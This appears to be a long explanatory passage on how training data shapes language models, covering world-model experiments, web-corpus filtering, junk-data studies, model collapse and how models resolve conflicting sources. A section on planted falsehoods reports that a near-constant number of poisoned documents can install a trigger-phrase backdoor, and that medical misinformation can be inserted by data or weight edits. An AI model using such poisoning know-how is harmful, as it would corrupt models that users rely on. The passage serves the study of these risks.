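Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The formulas show that the model's answers followed no consistent law of gravity, but they shouldn't be read as laws the model had learned, because the search program returns its best formula even when none fits well. A very simple method with access to the true physical state produced Newton's law in all five samples, so the data and the search weren't at fault.

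This weakens the argument about Brahe's notebook, that training to predict a planet's positions would favour discovering the law behind them. The predictions were already so accurate that knowing the law could have improved them only slightly.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained models on 20 million games, and the transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves, which its training objective had never required it to do.

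The training still helped. When fine-tuned to identify which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. The trained transformer had learned a lot about the game, but it learned best what helped it predict moves.

The researchers also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so being able to state a law doesn't ensure that a model will recognise where it applies. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

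### Three biases the orbit model lacked

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had failed, and traced the failure to three missing biases.

The first was spatial smoothness, the assumption that nearby positions are related. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each covering about 2 million kilometres, and treated every bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. The model represented each bin by 768 numbers that started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The model had to learn the order of the bins from the data.

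The model learned positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues tested it with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. The probe's R² for position was 0.86, where 1 means a perfect estimate and about 0 means the internal numbers don't help. In the model's internal map, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds, which is a poor basis for calculating a distance or a force.

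To see what would improve the map, they trained small models on simple waves and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of data points and V is the number of bins. Under this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The gains from more data slowed down in larger experiments, and longer lists of numbers for each bin hardly helped beyond a length of about eight. Reducing the number of bins worked much better. More data and a larger model were thus poor substitutes for a better encoding.

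Entering the coordinates as numbers removes the problem, but it exposes the lack of a second bias, towards stability. To predict a whole orbit, a model must use each prediction as input for the next, so small errors build up. Bins at least round each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions, but without them the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so the model learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. Models that used plain numbers then outperformed those that used bins at every amount of data tested.

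These two changes gave more accurate orbits, but the models still didn't represent forces precisely. For that they needed a third bias, temporal locality, which is the assumption that the next state depends only on the very recent past. Newton's law has this property. If G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the star and **r** the planet's position relative to it, then over a short time step Δt

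**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (GM / r³) **r**(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of the star. The formula needs only the two most recent positions. But a transformer normally has access to a long history, known as its context, so it can instead fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue along the curve.

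Liu and colleagues trained models with different lengths of context and used probes to look for both kinds of quantity.

| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model represented Newton's forces almost perfectly when its context was short, and Kepler's ellipses when its context was long. The long-context model also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the more accurate model would have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

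These planets do move in ellipses, so a model that has learned the ellipse is right about them. Learning the force law instead would matter in a new situation, such as a second star passing close by, because the law would still hold but the orbits would no longer be ellipses. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a model that has learned the mechanism could handle such a case, but they describe this as speculation.

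It's also less clear that they have repaired the original model. They used probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test that the original model had failed, and a model can contain a quantity without using it in a new task. They also gave every star the same mass, whereas the masses varied in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, and a star's pull can't be worked out from two positions alone. They chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They regard locality as a very general assumption about nature, but someone studying an unknown law would not know how much history to leave out.

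The experiments show that a model can predict accurately without having the right explanation, and that changing its encoding and context can change which explanation it represents. But they used small models trained on a single task. A large language model learns from text about thousands of subjects, including physics textbooks, so representing a force would help it with many more predictions. These results can't show how often it does represent one.

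### Biases that come from predicting text

Training on text adds biases of its own. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

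Bayes's rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 100 to 1, but the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common in text. If the model uses frequency as its prior, it will favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. The same prior helps when the message is garbled and the ordinary reading is correct.

Models that reason step by step show this effect less. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. Models that can write and run programs can avoid the problem entirely on ciphers, because a program shifts the letters correctly whatever they spell, but this only works for tasks with an exact procedure.

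The other bias is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in models that had learned a fact in one direction only. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's mother 79% of the time, but when given the mother's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does not make A more probable after B. The curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. A model can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

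Those percentages are for GPT-4 in 2023, and the Tom Cruise question is no longer a fair test, because many articles about the reversal curse now state the fact in both directions. Developers can reduce the problem by also training on text with the order reversed. A model with web search can look up the answer, and one that reasons at length can list likely candidates and check each in the direction it learned. These methods work best for well-known people, since a model is unlikely to list an obscure person as a candidate.

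## Errors and imbalances in web data, and what filtering removes

Before training a language model, developers discard most of the web text they collect. Their filters remove copies, spam, broken text and pages in unwanted languages, but don't check whether the remaining pages are true. Large models perform surprisingly well despite meaningless text in their training data, but there is much less reason to think they do so despite false text that looks like good text.

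### From web crawl to training corpus

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. Companies rarely publish what they do with it, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released the data and code behind its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they reduced 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion.

| Step | Documents left | Share of the original |
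|---|---|---|
| Extract text from 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Apply simple rules and keep only English | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Remove passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Sample by topic and quality | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The simple rules drop pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters or a lot of repetition. When several pages differ only in a header or footer, the pipeline keeps the most recently crawled one. About one document in 80 remains at the end, but less of the web is lost than this implies, because Common Crawl visits many sites repeatedly and stores the same page each time.

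A model trained on the same article a hundred times learns to repeat its claims, so keeping a single copy limits the influence of any one article, true or false. But the pipeline can't detect when a hundred people have restated the same mistake in their own words, so a popular misconception stays in the corpus as a hundred separate documents, even if all the writers got it from one source.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text a similar pipeline, DataComp-LM (DCLM), keeps. Its simple rules left 13% of a sample of Common Crawl, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier cut this to 2.1%. The English filter accounts for much of the loss. It would leave only 28.2% of the text if used alone, while the repetition filter alone would leave 45.3%.

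Filtered web pages made up 76% of the text in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, academic documents 13.6%, and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up only 0.04%.

### What a quality classifier measures

Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score pages for quality, using examples of good and ordinary text. The good examples came from four collections: one contains answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the other three are mostly conversations with chatbots or instructions and answers written by AI. The ordinary examples came from web pages that had passed only basic filters. A page gets a high score if its wording is more like the good examples than the ordinary ones.

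The classifier works mainly by adding up evidence from individual words and short phrases. "Aspirin is safe for children with flu" and "Aspirin is not safe for children with flu" differ by one word, so they would get nearly the same score, although only the second is good advice.

The score determines how often a page appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues give an example that discards the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. A mistake in a polished article could then appear seven times, while a casual forum post correcting it is discarded.

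Other developers define quality differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) describes filters that keep text that a small model trained on Wikipedia can easily predict. These filters favour neutral, semi-formal, third-person writing in standard American English. Another method is to give a language model a written definition of quality and ask it to rate the pages.

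Developers often choose between such filters by training models on the filtered data and comparing their test scores. This may indirectly favour accurate text, since a model trained on wrong answers would do badly on a test of facts. But it can do so only on subjects the tests cover, and only if the answer key is right.

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) state in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* that their pipeline does not verify facts and may keep misinformation, even though its classifier favours educational content.

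### When filtering makes a corpus more accurate

Mohri and colleagues worked out when a filter would improve a model's answers. They assumed that a model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant documents. Real models may weigh documents differently, but the assumption makes the effect of filtering easy to calculate. Suppose that a share p of the documents give the correct answer, and that a filter keeps a fraction a of the correct documents and a fraction b of the wrong ones. The correct share afterwards is

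p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The filter helps only if b is smaller than a. The table shows three invented filters applied to documents that are 90% correct.

| Correct documents kept | Wrong documents kept | Correct share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 20% | 82% |

The first filter discards 80% of the text without making the rest more accurate. The third makes the remaining text less accurate, which could happen if a false claim appeared mainly in well-written articles and its correction mainly in informal comments. The amount of text a filter removes is therefore no guide to whether it improves accuracy.

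Bad data come in several kinds, and ordinary filters deal with them very differently.

| Problem | Example | Likely effect of ordinary filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Menus, spam and scrambled words | Removes much of it |
| Falsehood | A polished article with a wrong drug dose | Does not check for it |
| Outdated fact | An old page that names a former president as the current one | Keeps it unless the page has a newer near-copy |
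| Uneven coverage | Very few pages in Javanese | Often makes it worse |
| Planted text | Pages written to change what a model learns | Removes it only if it resembles spam or a copy |
| Machine-written text | An article generated by a chatbot | May favour it, because some classifiers learn from chatbot answers |

### Gaps in coverage and outdated facts

Common Crawl is a skewed sample of the web and of human knowledge. Ziems and colleagues report that large crawls favour wikis, news sites, blogs and other sites where users write the content, and cover many languages but lean heavily towards English. An active minority of users writes most web content, and people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies are overrepresented among them. Ziems and colleagues also cite evidence that web data can reinforce social, cultural and political biases.

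The imbalance between languages can be enormous. The multilingual corpus mC4 covers 101 languages and contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The text in less common languages is also noisier.

Filters can widen these gaps. Ziems and colleagues report that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages called OpenWebText favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Software that identifies languages is unreliable for minority dialects, so filtering is more likely to remove pages in those dialects. Filters for offensive language are also often racially biased.

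Gaps in the training data can lead a model to produce falsehoods. A model trained on few documents about a town may guess at its history, much as models often invent details about software that doesn't exist. If outsiders wrote most of those documents, the model will also learn their mistakes about the town, with little local writing to correct them.

Developers also choose the balance of subjects in training data, partly to raise test scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on their tests. The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics, technology and software than the web does. It raised the average score, although scores fell on 13 of the 54 tasks. When they used tests that put more weight on mathematics or programming, the method produced a different mixture. Models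 may therefore know most about the subjects that are easiest to test.

Outdated facts are harder to filter, because a page can be well written and correct when published but become wrong later. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. If a government changed between those dates, the Wikipedia copy would be wrong and some of the web pages would be right. Keeping only the newest of several nearly identical pages helps when a site makes a small correction to a page, but not when the old claim remains on other sites.

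### How often web pages contradict a known answer

Mohri and colleagues checked on a small scale how many false statements Common Crawl contains. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and searched the crawl for documents with matching keywords. They then asked the language model GPT-5 mini whether each document supported the correct answer, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the average number of documents per question.

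| Subject | Support the answer | Contradict it | Related, but do neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

In the three sciences, about 6 to 8% of the documents that took a side were wrong. A model that followed the majority would usually get these questions right, which may be why models trained on unchecked web text do so well on academic tests.

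The result probably makes the web look more accurate than it is on other subjects. The check was limited to subjects with rare, distinctive keywords, such as medical genetics. People who write about medical genetics usually know something about it, whereas many more people write about diets, crime and history. The questions in TruthfulQA, on which larger models once did worse, concern common misconceptions. The check also relied on a single language model to interpret each document.

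### Training on the unfiltered web

If filters don't check facts, developers might do just as well without them. Mohri and colleagues tested this in the first part of their study. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, ranging from one with only the English filter to one with the full DCLM pipeline. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and varied the number of training passes over the data.

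They measured the models mainly by loss, the average prediction error described earlier, on three collections of good English text. The smallest model did better with filtered data. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. Results on three multiple-choice tests were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

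The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of 670 million tokens, or about 14 million, which might have been too little to learn from. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of strictly filtered text. The unfiltered and loosely filtered samples still did better.

They then added obviously bad text, either invented words made from random letters or real web pages with the words shuffled. In the most extreme case, there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Both kinds made the smallest model worse, but the random letters did less harm as models got larger. The shuffled pages eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, except in the most extreme case, where its loss was still falling when training ended.

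Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words belong together. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still links France with Paris. The first few words usually show that a page is scrambled, so the model doesn't start scrambling its own sentences. When the model predicts the first word, it has no earlier words to go on, and the benefit of the shuffled text disappeared in that case.

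The researchers use a simplified mathematical model to explain why size matters. Suppose the data contain several separate patterns, and pattern j adds σⱼ² to the error of a model that fails to learn it. A model with room for only r patterns learns the r largest, so its avoidable error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

In an invented example, two useful patterns have values of 9 and 1, and a pattern found only in junk text has a value of 4. A model with room for only two patterns learns the ones with values of 9 and 4 and misses the useful one with a value of 1. With room for three, it learns all of them, and the junk does no harm.

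The larger the dataset, the more computing power it takes before filtering stops helping. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass through the data to overtake one trained on a standard filtered version when the unfiltered sample had 670 million tokens, but about ten passes when it had 10 billion. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole 240-trillion-token crawl without filters would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). They put the largest training runs so far at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

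Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens read. At 600 tokens per parameter, one of the ratios in the study, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters, which would read the entire crawl about 40 times. The estimate is very uncertain because the crawl is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample tested. The researchers expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is limited.

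More basically, the study gives only limited evidence about whether a model's beliefs are true. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict a false sentence very well. The multiple-choice tests covered basic science and common sense, not popular misconceptions or disputed subjects.

Mohri and colleagues accept that false text could do harm where meaningless text does not. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. Random letters contain no claim for a model to learn, and pages scrambled at random still tend to put the right names together. A coherent error, such as a false article in good English, gives a clear wrong answer and may be written in the same style as a true article.

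### The "brain rot" experiments

A study of social media posts seems to contradict these results. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four finished models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from Twitter (now X).

They defined junk in two ways. The first definition covered short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second, a language model picked out posts with superficial content, such as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait. Its choices agreed with human judgements 76% of the time. After this training, every model received the same brief training on examples of following instructions.

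The table shows how the effect on Llama 3 8B changed with the share of junk. The scores are percentages on a school science test that requires step-by-step reasoning and on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, with short popular posts as junk | Long texts, with short popular posts as junk | Reasoning, with superficial posts as junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 |
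| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| Before training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 |

Across the four models, both kinds of junk affected reasoning and the handling of long texts, with a Hedges' g of more than 0.3. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four models.

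The main damage was to how the models worked through a question. In over 70% of the wrong answers on the reasoning test, the model skipped its reasoning and went straight to an answer, and this share reached 84% after training on short popular posts. The researchers then tried to repair the damage with ten times as many instruction examples, but even the best repaired model scored 17.3 percentage points below the original on the reasoning test.

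The two studies can both be right because they used bad text differently. Mohri and colleagues trained new models on a broad mixture of good text with added junk. Xing and colleagues trained finished models further, with tweets as the last large body of training text and junk in place of better posts. A model trained on a mixture can learn that some documents are short and careless while others are long and careful, but a model that ends its training on short posts alone may start to write like them by default.

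The results for mixtures support this explanation. When only 20% of the posts were short and popular, the scores barely changed. Superficial posts did almost no harm to reasoning even at 80%. When a model sees bad text, and how much of the data is bad, may therefore matter more than whether the corpus contains any.

Neither study shows what the models came to believe. Xing and colleagues included conspiracy theories among the superficial posts but did not test whether the models came to believe them.

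### Planted falsehoods

Some people put false text on the web so that models will learn from it. A company might plant praise for its product, or an attacker might try to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. One might expect larger models to resist this better because they train on more clean text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They needed nearly the same number of planted documents to install a backdoor in each model. The largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the planted documents could make up a share 43 times smaller. They found the same pattern when they planted documents during fine-tuning.

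The result may not apply fully to false beliefs. Almost no ordinary document contains a backdoor's secret phrase, so little in the training data counteracts the planted documents. Someone who wants a model to believe that Paris is in Denmark has to outweigh the many pages that put it in France. Far fewer pages would contradict a false claim about an obscure drug or a small company.

Medical research suggests that planted facts are also a practical risk. In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing a tiny share of a training corpus with medical misinformation made models more likely to give harmful medical answers, though they still did about as well as others on standard medical tests. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) reported that false medical facts could also be inserted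 by editing a model's weights directly, without changing its general performance. A good overall score can't rule out a serious error on one subject, because a test with a few thousand questions will miss most individual facts.

### Machine-written text

Language models have written a growing share of the text on the web. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each generation of models learned from the output of the one before, the later models lost the rarer parts of the original data. This effect is known as model collapse.

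Rare facts can disappear when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose that one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and that each of the 1,000 new documents a model writes has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

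In 2024, however, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In the example, every later model could still train on the original document. Developers normally keep their older human-written data, so the extreme form of collapse is unlikely, although rare facts could still become a smaller share of the training data.

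Developers now also add machine-written text on purpose. After the main pretraining stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, programming and question answering. Language models had generated or rewritten nearly half of this text, including questions and answers based on Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles. Developers can check much of the mathematics and programming automatically, but not a question-and-answer pair about history. If a Reddit post was wrong, or the model made a mistake when rewriting it, the error enters the corpus as a clear question with a confident answer, a style that quality classifiers score highly.

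## How training settles contradictions between sources

Filtered documents still contradict one another. Two pages may give different dates for the same battle, and nothing in pretraining marks either date as correct. A model's answer depends on how often each claim appears, whether the wrong sources repeat the same error, and what kind of document each claim appears in. It also depends on the method used to choose an answer from the model's probabilities.

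### Reproducing the mix and taking the most probable answer

Return to the sentence that 70% of documents complete with the right city and 30% with a wrong one. If a model gives the right city a probability of q, its average error is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. A model that predicts this text as well as possible therefore reproduces the disagreement in its sources. If it samples from its probabilities, it will name the wrong city 30% of the time.

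Such a model can't do better than the best of the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the case where each person is equally likely to have written any given example. The model's expected score is then the average of the individual scores, which can't be higher than the best of them.

A setting called temperature can adjust the probabilities a model draws from, making its choice more or less random. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The right city's 70% becomes 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. Close to zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. In effect, it gives the answer most common in the documents, and the user isn't told that 30% of them disagreed.

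### When a majority is more accurate than its members

Suppose a question has two possible answers and five sources each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, because there are ten such combinations, each with a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4². The chance that exactly four are right is 25.9%, and that all five are right, 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any single source.

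The table shows what happens with other sets of sources.

| Sources | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 independent sources, each right 60% of the time | 68% |
| 101 independent sources, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| 105 pages, made up of 21 copies of each of 5 such sources | 68% |
| 101 copies of one such source | 60% |
| 101 independent sources, each right 40% of the time | 2% |
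| 101 sources, of which 60 repeat the same falsehood | 0% |

A majority vote among sources improves accuracy when their errors differ and cancel out. Copying removes this benefit because the copies repeat the same mistake. If 60 of 101 sources share a misconception, the majority vote will be wrong, while a source picked at random has a 41 in 101 chance of avoiding it.

The right answer can win with less than half the votes. If sources are right only 20% of the time but spread their errors evenly over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 1.6% of the votes, so with enough sources the right answer wins easily.

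### Chess models that played better than their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this effect with chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of games from Lichess, a free chess website. The records contained only the moves and results, with no pictures of the board, list of rules or player ratings. For each model, the researchers set a maximum rating and left out games by stronger players. They then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

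At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but they did not surpass their training data at higher temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its data at any setting.

A weak player may play sensibly for many moves and then make a serious mistake. If different players make different mistakes, the good move is the most common one in each position. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time at the lowest temperature, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 points in some. Avoiding a few serious mistakes was probably enough to raise its rating.

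The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its players' moves varied too little. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the moves did vary less in the dataset with the higher limit. Those positions came mostly from openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it.

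### The conditions for surpassing every source

The theorem behind these results is that a model can surpass all its sources at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer scores better than the best source. Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition holds in two cases. In the first, a single source gives correct answers mixed with some random ones. In the second, several sources each answer correctly on a different subject and at random on the rest.

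For example, suppose that a chemist and a historian write equally often about both subjects, and that every question has ten possible answers. Each person is always right about their own subject and guesses at random on the other. On a chemistry question, the right answer gets a probability of (100% + 10%)/2 = 55%, and each wrong answer gets 5%. The most probable answer is always right, whereas each person is right only 55% of the time across both subjects.

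If the historian gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time, the right and wrong answers tie at 50%, and a second historian with the same misconception would put the wrong answer in the majority. So the most important condition is that errors vary. The proof also assumes unlimited training data and questions like those seen in training.

Zhang and colleagues say that the effect they found removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

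### Choosing and combining sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways a model can surpass its sources. They tested all three using a large set of invented facts about fictional people, places and things. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs.

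This voting effect is called skill denoising. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest, a model trained on answers from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. But at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 20% of the time on the other's, and each writes 90% of the documents on their own subject. A model that gives each answer as often as the documents do is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% of the time on both subjects. Each person averages 55% across the two subjects, so the model is more accurate overall than either of them, even though it doesn't favor the most common answer.

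For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that this can happen only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each source does on a question, g is the share of the documents on that question that each source wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In the example, the lawyer's advantage on legal questions is 0.7 in accuracy and 0.8 in share of documents, and the doctor has the same advantages on medical ones. The average is therefore 0.56. If each wrote mainly about the other's subject, it would be −0.56.

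In the experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. But every expert tested strongly favoured the areas they knew, and was at least five times as likely to write down a fact from a fully familiar area as one from an area they knew nothing about. Real writers may be less selective, so a misconception about a popular subject such as diet may outnumber its corrections. That would help to explain the early TruthfulQA results.

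The remaining route, skill generalisation, combines facts that no single source connected. One expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that place, but neither can say who governs the person's birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names often appear together. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. Combining facts can give a model true answers that none of its sources contained, but an error in either fact can make the answer false.

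### Random errors and coherent errors

The errors in the chess games and the simulated data varied. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compared varied errors with consistent ones. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version withdraws three claims made in the first.

Krestnikov trained small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced the mix would give correct and wrong solutions equal probability. In one set the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

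The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer, and this can be misleading. Suppose that a random error could take any of ten forms and that the model can't tell which will appear. It gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer beats any particular wrong answer by ten to one, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error generator could produce:

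share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all the possible wrong answers)

A share of 50% means no preference. The table gives the results.

| Parameters | Share of the correct answer, random errors | Share of the correct answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

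With random errors, the largest of these models favoured the correct answer, at nine points above 50%. The figure would have been 77.6%, an advantage about three times as large, if the correct answer had been compared only with the error that appeared in the training data. The low figures for small models don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, the smallest model gave a third of its probability to wrong answers even when trained only on correct solutions, while the largest gave them almost none.

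The models did not favour correct solutions over those based on the false rule at any size. They favoured the correct solutions slightly less than half the time, mainly because the false ones were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the models favoured the correct one 46.7 to 49.3% of the time.

The effect is clearer when the models write their own answers. Models with 86 million parameters, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. A false rule competes more strongly with the correct answer because it gives the same wrong answer to a problem each time, while random errors are spread over many different answers.

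Frequency also matters. When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, rising to 90% at four to one. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct answer still had a 36% share, well above the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

Krestnikov found a similar result in Wikipedia text. One set of altered paragraphs followed a fixed scheme, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of comparisons.

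### Errors with a pattern that the model can learn

Errors can also vary predictably. In another set of experiments, Krestnikov produced wrong answers by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. The last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied determined the amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. The models in these experiments had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

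| How the training data chose the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From ten amounts, according to one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The evidence does not establish that the models preferred a learnable falsehood to the truth. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65% of the probability when compared directly with the specific wrong answer in the data. The rest of the probability on the wrong side came from other wrong answers of the same kind. The models may have been less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov could not rule this out because only the ratios between the probabilities were still available.

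Models favored the correct answer over one false rule, which added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, so being consistent isn't always enough for a false rule to do as well as the correct one. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

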